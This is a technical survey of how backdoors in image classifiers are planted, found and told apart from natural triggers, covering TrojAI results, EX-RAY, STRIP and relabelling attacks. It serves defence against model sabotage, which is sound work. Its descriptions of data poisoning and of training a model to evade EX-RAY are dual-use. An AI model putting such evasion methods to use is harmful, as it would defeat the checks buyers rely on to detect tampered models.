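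Even a real effect would not amount to a trigger. The marker M counts every kind of mistake, so a high score does not show that the model misclassifies bases as one particular class. The owner of a base also cannot change its longitude. The owner could build a sports field, but the satellite test did not cover fields, because this kind of audit can check only the attributes in its metadata. Reese and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and it is most useful as a low-effort way to choose conditions for a proper experiment.

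### Objects that become triggers after relabelling

Some public datasets record which objects appear in each photograph. *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) used these records to find objects that could serve as triggers, so that researchers could study physical backdoors without staging thousands of photographs.

They drew a graph in which each point is a type of object and each line between two points is labelled with the number of photographs that show both. They kept lines with at least 15 photographs and looked for well-connected points, since an object that appears alongside many others can be used to attack many classes. From the neighbours of each candidate, they then chose classes that rarely appear together, so that the classifier would not confuse them with the trigger. In Open Images, a large collection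 of photographs with several labels each, "jeans" was one such trigger, and its victim classes included guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas and horses.

Wenger and colleagues then changed some of the labels. For example, a photograph of a guitar and jeans might get the label "horse", while photographs of guitars without jeans kept their original label. They trained networks on ten-class datasets in which a fifth of the training pictures had such false labels. They call the attack success rate "trigger accuracy", the term used in the table.

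| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Images | No backdoor | 79% | 0% |
| Open Images | Relabelled | 72% | 68% |
| ImageNet | No backdoor | 81% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Relabelled | 70% | 58% |

The paper's "natural backdoors" are planted backdoors made from natural material, because somebody deliberately changed the labels to create the response. Before relabelling, the objects did not push pictures into the chosen target classes, which supports this reading, though they might have favoured other classes that nobody tested. The natural part is the supply of photographs, which lets an attacker poison a dataset without editing any pixels.

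A pixel search can do badly when the trigger is an object. Neural Cleanse flagged the correct target class in only 16% of these models. Spectral signatures, a method that looks for training pictures that produce unusual activity inside the network, caught about 65% of the relabelled pictures, but removing them and retraining lowered the attack's success by only 4% on average.

The attack lowered clean accuracy by seven points on Open Images and 11 on ImageNet. A later paper, *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025), reports an average loss of only 0.2%, with successful attacks that relabel as little as 0.1% of the training pictures. It uses an optimised trigger instead of searching for a ready-made object. It also explains that relabelling usually hurts accuracy because features that go with the relabelled pictures appear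 in ordinary test pictures too, which the model then misclassifies.

### Automatic searches since 2025

Marking every object in every picture takes a lot of work, and the same problem limits attempts to correct a model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods, and all but one need somebody to label which pictures contain the misleading feature.

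*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) proposes a method that does not need those labels. It blurs each training picture and flags the ones whose predicted class changes. The paper applies this to Waterbirds, a benchmark in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. Heavy blur removes the details of the bird but leaves the colours of the background, so a changed prediction may mean that the background is unusual for that type of bird. A person would still have to look at the flagged pictures to work out what they have in common, and a buyer without the supplier's training set cannot use the method.

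An automated agent can search for triggers when given only the model. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built one around the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent guesses which attribute the vision model relies on, generates or edits pictures to test the guess, and reads the vision model's scores. It then checks its conclusion on ten new pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. If the two groups' scores do not separate clearly, it revises the guess and tries again, for up to ten rounds. A full run costs about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes.

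Li and colleagues tested it on 130 artificial models covering 18 kinds of reliance, such as a bird detector that scores lower without a beach. The agent's conclusions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of earlier methods that did not revise their guesses. They also tested it on ten models with two attributes each. It found both attributes in four of the five models that needed them together, but in only one of the five where either was enough, probably because it stops once it has found one. This limitation matters for natural trojans because a clean model can have several triggers that work separately.

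The agent also found that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. The average pedestrian score was 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one on real photographs, compared with 0.54 and 0.33 on generated pictures. The gap may be larger in real photographs partly because people away from crosswalks differ in other ways, such as being farther from the camera. Generated pictures have their own biases. The image generator almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. The agent needed more rounds to find that a tie detector relied on men when the generator also favoured men.

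In the agent's final check, both groups of pictures contain the object the model should recognise. The check can therefore show that YOLOv8 misses pedestrians away from crosswalks, but it does not test whether a crosswalk makes the model detect a pedestrian who is not there. An engineer who suspected that a roadside reflector made the traffic-sign model predict "speed limit" would instead need to add the reflector to photographs of stop signs, change nothing else, and count how many predictions switch to "speed limit".

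## Testing whether a trigger was planted

An engineer can confirm that a sticker or reflector works as a trigger by counting how many labels it changes, but this doesn't show where the trigger came from. The undetectability proofs show that some backdoors leave no evidence of their origin. With an ordinary poisoned model, the engineer can examine the trigger's appearance, size and success rate, the features it activates inside the network, and the training data if the supplier will share it.

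### Appearance, size and success rate

A recovered pattern's appearance can mislead an engineer about whether it was planted. A beak or an antler suggests something the model learned from ordinary pictures, and a plain yellow square suggests sabotage. But a search of a poisoned model can settle on a wing instead of the planted rectangle, and an attacker can use a hat or an optimised flower pattern as the trigger. A close match is stronger evidence of planting if the engineer already suspected that particular trigger. Many of the patches that Reese and colleagues optimised against poisoned traffic-sign models resembled the polygons the test teams had planted.

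A trigger's size is a poor guide to whether it was planted, although scanners such as Neural Cleanse treat a very small trigger as a sign of planting. The planted polygons in TrojAI's second round covered from 85 to 3,200 pixels, and the natural patch on the VGG16 was about a fifth of the size of the planted one that Tao and colleagues compared it with. Size is no better a guide for photo filters. *DECK* (2022), a study of triggers that change the whole picture, measured how much two planted filters changed each picture. Most of the changes were similar in size to those made by natural triggers on a normally trained model, or larger.

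The success rate doesn't reliably distinguish planted triggers from natural ones either. TrojAI's planted triggers worked almost every time, but the natural patch on the VGG16 worked nearly as often, and the objects that Wenger and colleagues planted as triggers in ImageNet models worked far less often.

### Comparing sizes in both directions

Trigger size is more informative when the engineer also measures the reverse attack. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) reason in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* that if two classes look alike, a small pattern can turn either one into the other. A planted trigger usually makes only one direction easy. In a clean traffic-sign model from TrojAI's fourth round, their search found small patterns that turned class 4 into class 20 and 20 into 4. In a poisoned model from the same round, a small pattern turned class 13 into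 class 1, but the reverse was much harder.

The appendix to Liu and colleagues' *EX-RAY* lists the trigger size for every pair of classes in one poisoned and one clean CIFAR-10 model, which allows a rough check of this idea. The table shows four of those pairs.

| Model | Direction | Trigger size | Size in reverse | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 1 to 0, planted | 21 | 48 | 2.3 |
| Poisoned | 8 to 0, not planted | 21 | 48 | 2.3 |
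| Poisoned | 6 to 2, not planted | 23 | 54 | 2.3 |
| Clean | 3 to 5, the smallest trigger | 24 | 33 | 1.4 |

No pair in the clean model has a ratio above 1.8, so the comparison separates these two models. But it doesn't identify the planted trigger, because two other pairs in the poisoned model look just like it. The trigger from 8 to 0 may be a side effect of the poisoning, because it has the same target class as the planted one, but that doesn't explain the trigger from 6 to 2. Two models are far too few to set a threshold.

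The reasoning depends on how similar the classes are. An attacker who plants a trigger between two similar signs may produce one that is small in both directions. A natural trigger between dissimilar classes, perhaps caused by a background that often appears with one of them, may be small in only one direction.

### How EX-RAY compares features

EX-RAY examines the network's internal features rather than the size of the pattern. It takes a trigger that another scanner has found and checks whether the trigger uses the same features that normally separate the victim class from the target class. If it does, EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural.

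The method cuts the network in two at a hidden layer. Let g be the part before the cut and h the part after it, so that g turns a picture into a list of neuron values and h turns those values into a class. (In a convolutional network, each "neuron" here is a whole feature map, the output of one filter across the picture.) For a victim picture v and a target picture t, EX-RAY looks for the smallest mask M that satisfies both

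h(M · g(v) + (1 − M) · g(t)) = victim class

h((1 − M) · g(v) + M · g(t)) = target class

A mask value of 1 swaps a neuron's value between the two pictures, a value of 0 leaves it unchanged, and a value in between mixes the two. Swapping the masked neurons must give each picture the other's prediction.

A solution always exists, because swapping every neuron swaps the predictions. The search starts with every neuron swapped and shrinks the mask, with a heavy penalty whenever either condition fails. It pairs victim and target pictures at random and looks for one mask that works across the pairs. It then repeats the search using victim pictures with and without the trigger.

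This gives two masks. M₁ contains the features that separate the two classes, and M₂ contains the features through which the trigger acts. EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural if

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > 0.8 × min(ΣM₁, ΣM₂)

In other words, the overlap must exceed 80% of the smaller mask.

### A toy case with six neurons

Suppose the hidden layer has six neurons, and the rest of the network adds up how much each one raises or lowers the score for "speed limit" relative to "stop". If the total is positive, the network classifies the image as "speed limit". All the numbers are invented.

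| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | −2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Speed-limit sign | +3 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +6 |
| Stop sign with sticker A | +3 | +3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Stop sign with sticker B | −2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | +6 | +5 | +5 |
| Stop sign with sticker C | −2 | −2 | +4 | +4 | 0 | 0 | +4 |

Swapping neurons 1 and 2 between the ordinary stop sign and the speed-limit sign changes the totals to +4 and −4, so both predictions change. No single neuron and no other pair can do this, so M₁ is {1, 2}.

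Sticker A also acts through neurons 1 and 2, so M₂ is {1, 2}. The overlap is 2, which is more than 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so EX-RAY classifies the sticker as natural. Sticker B acts through neurons 5 and 6, which don't help tell the two signs apart. The overlap is 0, so EX-RAY classifies it as planted.

Sticker C is a natural trigger, but EX-RAY wrongly classifies it as planted. Neurons 3 and 4 differ slightly between the two signs, but too little to enter the smallest mask. An optimised pattern that activates them strongly can still flip the label. Sticker C's mask is {3, 4}, so the overlap is again 0, which EX-RAY takes as evidence of a planted trigger.

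### Why the swap has to work both ways

A trigger can suppress the victim's features instead of adding the target's, so a search that enforced only the change from victim to target could miss how the trigger works. Liu and colleagues give an example from a clean model in TrojAI's third round, where the natural trigger resembled the symbol on the target sign. Even so, the two one-way masks had only one entry in common, while the two-way masks overlapped heavily.

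Even two-way masks can differ by chance, because the search is random and may have only a few pictures to use. EX-RAY therefore also tests each mask in the other's comparison. It classifies the trigger as natural if the neurons in M₁ also swap the predictions between plain and triggered victim pictures, and those in M₂ also swap them between the two classes. The main text requires a success rate above 0.8 for every swap, but the appendix gives the default threshold as 0.1. The appendix's sensitivity test varies the threshold from 0.7 to 0.95, which fits 0.8 better. A threshold of 0.1 would make it very easy to misclassify a planted trigger as natural.

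### The junco and the blue octagons

The patch that makes the classifier label hummingbirds as juncos corresponds to sticker A, because the patch shows a junco's eyes and beak, which are among the features that distinguish the two birds.

In a clean TrojAI model, two classes of sign were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. ABS, the scanner that starts from individual neurons, found a patch that resembled the target's symbol and wrongly reported the model as trojaned, as did Neural Cleanse. Liu and colleagues compared the masks and found that they shared most of their features. In a poisoned model from the same round, where the planted trigger was a purple polygon, the masks had little in common.

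A simpler test, comparing neuron values directly, gave the wrong result. Victim pictures with a natural trigger should resemble target pictures inside the network, so the distance between the two sets of values should be smaller than with a planted trigger. Instead it was larger, at 0.74 for the octagon model and 0.59 for the poisoned one. The distance is a sum that counts every neuron equally, including those that don't affect which of the two classes the network chooses.

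Attribution methods score each neuron by how much it contributes to the output. Liu and colleagues used one called DeepLift to pick the most important 10% of neurons for each set of pictures, and compared values only for neurons picked for both sets. The distances were 0.21 for the octagon model and 0.22 for the poisoned one, too close to tell the models apart. A neuron that responds to blue octagons may be important for recognising both signs, but it cannot help to distinguish them. EX-RAY's masks leave such neurons out because swapping them changes nothing.

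### Results on TrojAI rounds 2 to 4

Liu and colleagues ran EX-RAY on the triggers that ABS found in TrojAI's training models from rounds 2 to 4 and in 24 ImageNet models. They counted a model as clean if every trigger in it was natural. Each arrow in the table goes from ABS alone to ABS with EX-RAY. The last column gives the accuracy of a detector that labels every model clean.

| Models | Poisoned models detected | Clean models flagged | Accuracy | Always "clean" |
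|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 | 71.0% → 88.3% | 66.7% |
| Round 2, filters | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 | 62.6% → 87.4% | 66.7% |
| Round 3, polygons | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 | 70.2% → 87.0% | 66.7% |
| Round 3, filters | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 | 52.8% → 81.2% | 66.7% |
| Round 4, polygons | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 | 44.2% → 85.9% | 77.9% |
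| Round 4, filters | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 | 53.1% → 80.9% | 58.3% |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 → 7 of 7 | 7 → 0 of 17 | 70.8% → 100% | 70.8% |

Liu and colleagues report that EX-RAY removes 78–100% of false positives, increases false negatives by 0–30% and raises accuracy by 17–41 percentage points. The 100% and 0% figures both come from the small ImageNet set. On the TrojAI models alone, EX-RAY removed 78–91% of the false positives and lost 15–30% of the correct detections. Liu and colleagues call that loss small, but it may be too large for a buyer worried about sabotage.

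The largest gain in accuracy is also due in large part to how poorly ABS did without EX-RAY. ABS was deliberately set to accept large triggers, so that it would miss few planted ones and give EX-RAY many natural ones to remove. With this setting, ABS alone did much worse on the round 4 polygons than a detector that labeled every model clean. EX-RAY beat that detector by 8 points there and by 14 to 23 points in the other TrojAI tests.

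TrojAI's separate test sets provide better evidence, because IARPA ran those tests and kept the models' origin secret. Liu and colleagues first tuned their settings on the training models. They report the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a detector scores a random poisoned model higher than a random clean one. Adding EX-RAY to ABS raised this from 0.736 to 0.892 in round 2, from 0.822 to 0.900 in round 3 and from 0.549 to 0.902 in round 4.

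EX-RAY's advantage over simpler comparisons is smaller than the octagon case suggests. On the round 2 filters, EX-RAY reached 87.4% accuracy and the DeepLift comparison reached 86.9%. On the polygons, the DeepLift comparison left 11 false positives to EX-RAY's 19, but it kept only 152 of the 254 correct detections.

EX-RAY also helps less when the scanner it follows is already accurate. After Neural Cleanse on the round 2 polygons, it cut false positives from 332 to 73 and correct detections from 180 to 127. After a TrojAI entry from the research institute SRI, which used a trained classifier to judge its triggers, it cut false positives from 17 to 9 and correct detections from 120 to 119.

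### What one verdict is worth

Among the round 2 models that ABS flagged for polygon triggers, EX-RAY classified the trigger as planted in 78% of the poisoned models (198 of 254) and 9% of the clean ones (19 of 218). A "planted" result therefore multiplies the odds that a flagged model is poisoned by about 9, and a "natural" result divides them by about 4.

If the engineer puts the chance of sabotage at 10% after the first scan, a "planted" verdict raises it to about 50% and a "natural" one lowers it to just under 3%. In the other five TrojAI tests, a "planted" verdict multiplies the odds by only 4 to 7, which would raise 10% to between 30% and 44%. A "planted" verdict is useful evidence, but too weak to justify accusing a supplier of sabotage. The figures also depend on the supplier's model resembling TrojAI's convolutional networks from 2020 and 2021.

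### Where EX-RAY fails

EX-RAY should fail when a saboteur's trigger uses the target class's own features. In one poisoned TrojAI model, one class's sign had a white border and the other's had a red border, and the planted trigger happened to be a red polygon. The trigger was so similar to the features that distinguished the two classes that EX-RAY classified it as natural. A saboteur could do this deliberately, for example by using a junco's beak as the trigger for "junco".

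A natural trigger can also look planted, as sticker C does. Liu and colleagues found this in a clean model whose two signs looked alike, even in their central symbols. Small, arbitrary changes could flip the label without resembling anything that separates the signs. Many natural triggers look like noise to a person, but EX-RAY can still recognize them because it compares neurons instead of pixels. It classifies a noisy patch as natural if the patch activates the neurons that usually separate the classes, and it fails when a natural patch works through other neurons.

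An attacker who knows about EX-RAY can train the model to hide the difference. Liu and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 by adding a penalty that made victim pictures with the trigger produce neuron values like those of target pictures. With a light penalty, EX-RAY detected the poisoned model without flagging any of 20 clean ones. With a penalty 1,000 times heavier, it could detect the poisoned model only by also flagging 13 of the 20 clean ones. The attack succeeded 97% of the time, but the model's accuracy fell from 89% to 82%, which a buyer might notice.

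EX-RAY works better on large triggers made from recognisable objects, as long as the objects are not from the target class. One planted trigger combined a car and an airplane to produce the label "bird". The recovered pattern had wheels, which birds lack, so EX-RAY classified it as planted. In that test, EX-RAY cut false positives among 20 clean models from 20 to 4 and still detected all five poisoned models. The peer-reviewed version of the work, *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), presents the method mainly as a way to find large triggers like this.

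### Tests on incoming pictures

Some defences examine pictures as they reach the model. STRIP lays many clean pictures over the incoming one and checks whether the predicted class keeps changing. A planted trigger tends to survive the mixing and keep forcing the target class, while an ordinary picture gets lost in it. STRIP measures this by the entropy of the predictions:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of class i. With four classes, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of about 0.24, and four equal probabilities give 2. STRIP rejects pictures whose average entropy is suspiciously low.

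Tao and colleagues tested STRIP in 2022 on 20 normally trained ImageNet models, using 1,000 clean pictures and the same pictures with a natural trigger. They set the threshold so that STRIP would reject 1% of clean pictures, and counted a model as protected if STRIP accepted fewer than 20% of the triggered pictures. STRIP protected three models against universal patches, one against patches aimed at a single victim class, and none against triggers that changed the style of the picture.

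They attribute the failure to the features a natural trigger uses. The model learned these from ordinary pictures, and the overlaid pictures contain such features too, so the trigger's effect blends in with theirs. A planted colour patch stands out because it is foreign to the overlaid pictures.

A trigger that gets past STRIP isn't necessarily natural. A planted trigger that works on only one victim class might also lose its effect once pictures of other classes cover it, and so get past STRIP. Tao and colleagues' experiment used only natural triggers, so it couldn't measure how often this happens.

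Activation clustering gave a similar result. This method splits the outputs of the network's last hidden layer into two groups and measures how far apart the groups are. A clear gap is supposed to mean that some of the pictures carry a trigger. With natural triggers, the scores for mixed sets overlapped with those for clean sets, and many clean sets had wider gaps than the mixed ones.

### Judging the whole model by its weights

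Two 2024 papers present detectors that do not need a trigger. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* trains a linear classifier to tell poisoned models from clean ones by their weights. It evaluates the classifier on TrojAI models and on a 2022 competition in which the attackers designed their trojans to evade detection. *Advancing Security in AI Systems* first condenses the weights into a smaller set of features. It attributes the false alarms of two earlier scanners, TABOR and DLTND, to small natural features that behave like triggers.

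A weight classifier avoids that mistake because it does not search for patterns that work as triggers. It also tests whether anyone tampered with the model, which is what the buyer most needs to know. But it cannot show whether the sticker the engineer found is the planted trigger, a side effect of it or an unrelated natural trigger, whereas EX-RAY classifies each trigger individually.

It also has to learn from many models of known origin that resemble the suspect model. In *Advancing Security in AI Systems*, classifiers trained on TrojAI models worked well on models for MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, but those trained on MNIST models did not work well on TrojAI models. A buyer with one commercial traffic-sign model may have no suitable collection. EX-RAY needs only the suspect model, a trigger and a few clean pictures of each class.

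### The training data and a comparison model

If the supplier provides the training set, the engineer can search it for the sticker. Suppose 200 training photographs show the sticker and 190 of them are stop signs labelled "speed limit", while only 0.5% of the other photographs have a wrong label. At that rate, about one of the 200 would be mislabelled by chance, so the classifier almost certainly learned its response to the sticker from those labels. Somebody probably added them on purpose, though a contractor could also have mislabelled a whole batch by mistake.

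Finding nothing suspicious in the training data is much weaker evidence. Some attacks use only correct labels, and an attacker who edited the weights would leave the data untouched. In the hidden-trigger attack, which Liu and colleagues included in their tests, the trigger never appears in the training set. The attacker slightly alters pictures of the target class so that they still look normal, but the network's internal features for them resemble those for victim pictures carrying the trigger. A dishonest supplier could also hand over a cleaned copy of the data.

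The engineer can check for that by retraining the same type of network on the supplied data and testing the sticker on the new network. If the new network doesn't respond to the sticker, the supplied data may be incomplete or somebody may have changed the original network's weights after training. If it does respond, the data or the training method is enough to produce the response, but the data could still be poisoned.

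Training another network on independently collected photographs helps to show whether a trigger was planted. If the trigger works equally well on that network, it is probably natural, unless the two datasets share poisoned pictures. A weaker response is harder to interpret, because a smaller batch size alone weakened Tao and colleagues' natural triggers by around 20%. A drop in success rate from 90% to 70% could therefore be ordinary variation. The backdoored CIFAR-10 model in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* responded to its trigger almost three times as often as the clean model did. A gap of that size would be good evidence of planting, especially if it appeared across several comparison models.

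## How often detectors mistake clean models for trojaned ones

Engineers usually turn to EX-RAY or a comparison model only after a scanner has flagged something. That flag is weaker evidence of a trojan if the scanner also flags many clean models. TrojAI could measure this false-positive rate because its test teams had trained the models and knew which were clean.

### Clean models that fooled half the teams

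Reese and colleagues counted the clean models that were hard for several detectors. For each round, they took every team's best submission and used a score of 0.5 to separate "clean" from "poisoned". They called a clean model a candidate for a natural vulnerability if at least half the teams got it wrong. The table shows the five image-classifier rounds among the first 12.

| Round | Clean test models | Misjudged by at least half the teams | Share |
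|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7 | 14% |
| 2 | 72 | 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 144 | 11 | 8% |
| 4 | 144 | 6 | 4% |
| 11 | 108 | 1 | 1% |

That makes 27 of 518 models, or about 5%. The separate percentages are rough because the counts are small. With 2 errors in 72 models, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to nearly 10%.

These shares are not the false-positive rate of any one detector. Suppose three teams each flag 15% of clean models. At least two of them will flag the same clean model about 6% of the time if their mistakes are independent, and 15% of the time if they all flag the same models. A share of 5% could therefore come from detectors with considerably higher individual false-positive rates, and some candidates may be models that two teams flagged by coincidence.

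The choice of submissions also makes the detectors look better, because the best-scoring of several attempts tends to do worse on new models. Each team's best submission was the one with the lowest cross-entropy, a score that heavily penalizes confident wrong answers.

### What the misjudged models had in common

Reese and colleagues then used a permutation test to look for training settings that set the candidates apart from other clean models. The test compares the candidates with many random sets of clean models, each containing as many models as the candidate set. If the candidates' settings look more unusual than those of nearly all the random sets, chance is a poor explanation.

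As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that 48 of the 144 clean models in a round had the strongest available adversarial training, and that five of the six candidates were among them. Six models drawn at random from the 144 would include at least five with that training only about 1.6% of the time.

The actual test also handles settings with many possible values. For a numerical setting, it finds the share of each set's models at or below each value, and the distance between two sets is the largest difference between their shares at any value. For a setting with categories, such as the network's architecture, the distance is the largest difference in any category's share. The test averages the distance from the candidates to 10,000 random sets, then does the same for each random set against the others. The setting counts as significant if the candidates' average exceeds 95%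 of the random sets' averages.

In round 4, only the strength of adversarial training, measured by the ε of the adversarial examples used in training, passed the threshold. The candidates most often had the largest ε available. The number of classes, the architecture and the number of training examples did not pass.

This is a correlation in six models, and the detectors correctly classified many other clean models with a large ε. The test also checks each setting separately, so about one irrelevant setting in 20 will pass by chance. If a round recorded 15 such settings, all independent, the chance of at least one passing would be about 54%. The pattern appeared again among the text classifiers of round 5, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but it did not appear in every round.

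According to Liu and colleagues, IARPA introduced adversarial training in round 3 to push the classes further apart and suppress natural triggers. If it worked, the models with the most adversarial training should have had the fewest natural trojans, yet detectors misjudged them more often.

Many of the candidates may have no natural trojan at all. Adversarial training changes a model's weights and its response to small changes in the picture, and a detector tuned mostly on models with less of it could misclassify the candidates for that reason alone. Reese and colleagues had expected adversarial training to make poisoned models harder to detect by trigger inversion, and suggest that it may make clean ones harder to classify too. They did not confirm a natural trojan in any of the candidates. A more direct check would be to run the same trigger search on the candidates and on other clean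 models with the same ε, and see whether the candidates have smaller or stronger triggers.

### False alarms and the size limit

Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the 552 clean training models in round 2 have natural triggers, far more than 3%. They also varied the maximum trigger size that ABS could search for. With a limit of 3,200 pixels, the area of a square about 57 pixels wide, ABS could flag over 400 of the 552 models.

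A generous limit is tempting because some of the planted polygons in that round really were that large. But even if ABS had then caught all 276 models with planted polygons, at least 59% of its flags would have been wrong. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues chose a smaller limit for each round:

| Round | Largest trigger allowed | Clean images supplied | Clean models flagged in the polygon search |
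|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 pixels | 10–20 | 218 of 552 (39%) |
| 3 | 1,600 pixels | 10–20 | 208 of 504 (41%) |
| 4 | 1,200 pixels | 2–5 | 355 of 504 (70%) |

The "up to 40%" figure probably comes from the first row. In round 3, ABS flagged about the same share of clean models even though the size limit was almost twice as high, which is consistent with adversarial training having removed some natural triggers. In round 4, the limit was lower but the false-positive rate rose sharply, which Liu and colleagues attribute to having fewer clean images. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without the size limit and the number of clean images.

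The gap between 40% and 3% in round 2 has several causes:

- ABS needed only its own verdict to flag a model, whereas a model entered TrojAI's count only if half the teams' detectors agreed on the mistake.
- Liu and colleagues set ABS's size limit wide on purpose, whereas the teams tuned their submissions to score well.
- The best submissions probably included a filter for natural triggers already. ABS combined with EX-RAY led the round 2 leaderboard when Liu and colleagues wrote their paper, and in their own polygon test the combination flagged only 3.4% of the clean models.
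- The 40% comes from 552 training models and the 3% from 72 separate test models.

The larger figure better indicates how often a patch search will find something suspicious in a clean model. The smaller figure comes from specialists who had hundreds of similar models of known origin to practise on. A buyer who runs a downloaded scanner on one commercial traffic-sign model is closer to the situation behind the larger figure.

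### Patches on the round 11 models

These counts don't directly measure how strong a clean model's natural triggers are. To measure this, Reese and colleagues optimised patches against the traffic-sign classifiers of round 11. They wanted to know whether the clean models that are easiest to fool are also the ones that detectors misjudge. Detectors had misjudged only one of the round's clean models, too few to test this well, but the round did allow a comparison between clean and poisoned models.

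The team wanted patches that could pass for the planted polygons, so the patches had to go through the same processing. TrojAI's image generator places a sign on a crop of a background scene, then adds effects such as rain and fog. An optimiser cannot work backwards through some of those steps, so the team built a version of the generator that avoided this problem and produced almost identical pictures. They then searched for a patch that made the model misclassify pictures of one randomly chosen class in the same way each time.

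The pictures were 256 pixels square. Background patches sat in the top right corner, and the others on the sign itself.

| Position | Size | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 48 pixels wide (3.5% of the picture) | Consistently high |
| Background | 32 pixels wide (1.6%) | Slightly lower, more varied |
| Background | 16 pixels wide (0.4%) | Median usually below 20%, but high on some models |
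| On the sign | 50–75% of the sign | Much like the largest background patch, more varied |
| On the sign | 35–50% of the sign | Lower, more varied |
| On the sign | 5–15% of the sign | Higher on average than the smallest background patch |

The largest background patch works so well because the model effectively treats it as the main sign in the picture, so it is hardly a hidden trigger. The smallest patches on the sign are the ones that match the planted polygons.

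Reese and colleagues attacked each model five times from different random starts. They recorded the median result, which reflects how easy it is to find a good patch, and the best result, which better indicates the danger. The two can differ widely. If five runs gave 15%, 20%, 25%, 40% and 85% (invented figures), the median would be 25%, but an attacker would use the patch that scored 85%.

Patches worked about equally well on clean and poisoned models, and on average slightly worse on the poisoned ones. A scanner that only tested whether some patch works would therefore be almost useless for detecting tampering. However, a group of very successful small and medium patches on the sign appeared only in poisoned models.

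### When the search finds the planted trigger

Reese and colleagues examined the small patches on the sign that had succeeded more than 80% of the time on poisoned models. Among the patches that started from a class the test team had attacked when planting its trigger, 73% sent pictures to the same wrong class as that trigger, so the search had in effect rediscovered it. One patch caused the same relabelling as a planted photo filter, although a patch and a filter look nothing alike.

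Other patches started from classes without a planted trigger, and 18% of those patches still led to a planted trigger's target class. In a model with 28 classes and one planted trigger, a patch that led to a random wrong class would reach the planted target about 4% of the time (1 in 27). Against that baseline, 18% would suggest that poisoning makes the target class easier to reach in general, much as Sun and colleagues found when they built substitute triggers. If one model had several planted triggers, chance would explain more of the 18%.

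When Reese and colleagues removed every patch that shared a victim or target class with a planted trigger, the results for clean and poisoned models looked similar at all sizes and positions. This filter is a slightly crude way to separate natural triggers from planted ones, because it also removes natural triggers that happen to lead to the planted target class, and it can only remove patches from poisoned models.

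The 73% is encouraging for a buyer because a plain search often finds the planted trigger when it starts from the right class. But the buyer does not know which class that is, and the same search on a clean model will also return the best patch it finds.

### Black squares, noise and unfamiliar signs

A patch might also work simply by covering part of the picture. To test this, Reese and colleagues replaced the optimised content with plain black, with random noise, and with a traffic sign from outside the model's classes.

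In the background, black and noise patches had no effect at any size, presumably because the model treated them as scenery. The unfamiliar sign had some effect, but much less than an optimised patch. All three worked better on the sign itself, and black worked best, probably because it hides the symbol the model needs to identify the sign. When the patches covered only 5–15% of the sign, noise and the unfamiliar sign almost never reached 10%, while black still exceeded that on some models. The optimised patches worked best throughout.

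The big patches on signs therefore succeed partly because they block the sign, and a scanner should not count that effect as a trigger. An engineer can easily repeat this control by pasting a black patch of the same size in the same place and subtracting its success rate from that of the original patch.

### Are natural triggers weaker?

Reese and colleagues consider natural triggers less severe than planted ones because none of the relevant patches exceeded 80%, while the planted triggers reached almost 100%.

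The sentence containing this claim is hard to interpret. It makes more sense if it refers to the patches left after removing the small ones on the sign that share a victim or target class with a planted trigger. Taken literally, it refers to the removed patches, but that contradicts the preceding analysis, in which those patches scored above 80% and reproduced the planted relabelling.

Even under that reading, if only 18% of the strong patches from untouched classes ended at a planted target, the other 82% had no connection to a planted trigger and should exceed the 80% ceiling. The figures agree if the percentages describe all small patches rather than only the strong ones, or if the ceiling applies to each model's median over five starts. So 80% is better treated as a rough description than as a limit that no natural trigger can exceed.

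The comparison of clean and poisoned models does not depend on that sentence. Only poisoned models had the group of small patches with very high success rates, which is decent evidence that natural triggers of this kind were weaker in round 11. Reese and colleagues infer that natural vulnerabilities did not distort the programme's scores, but add that some still had worrying success rates.

### Why the ImageNet patch did better

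The VGG16 patch that Tao and colleagues found had a success rate of 93.82%, well above 80%. The two searches set very different tasks.

| | Small patches in round 11 | VGG16 patch |
|---|---|---|
| Position | On the sign | Wherever the search found it useful |
| Processing after the patch goes on | Effects such as rain and fog | None |
| Training of the model | Adversarial training of varying strength | Ordinary |
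| Pictures attacked | One randomly chosen class | All classes |
| What the figure describes | Many models, five starts each | One network, shown as an example |

Patch size does not seem to explain why the TrojAI patches are weaker. The VGG16 patch covers 0.9% of the picture. If a TrojAI sign filled a fifth of its picture, a patch on 5–15% of the sign would cover 1–3% of the picture, which is more than the VGG16 patch covers.

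The weather effects probably matter more. Rain or fog blurs the finely tuned pattern of an optimised patch, which has to work despite the blurring. The network learned during training to recognise planted polygons under the same effects, but an optimised patch has to rely on what the network learned about other things.

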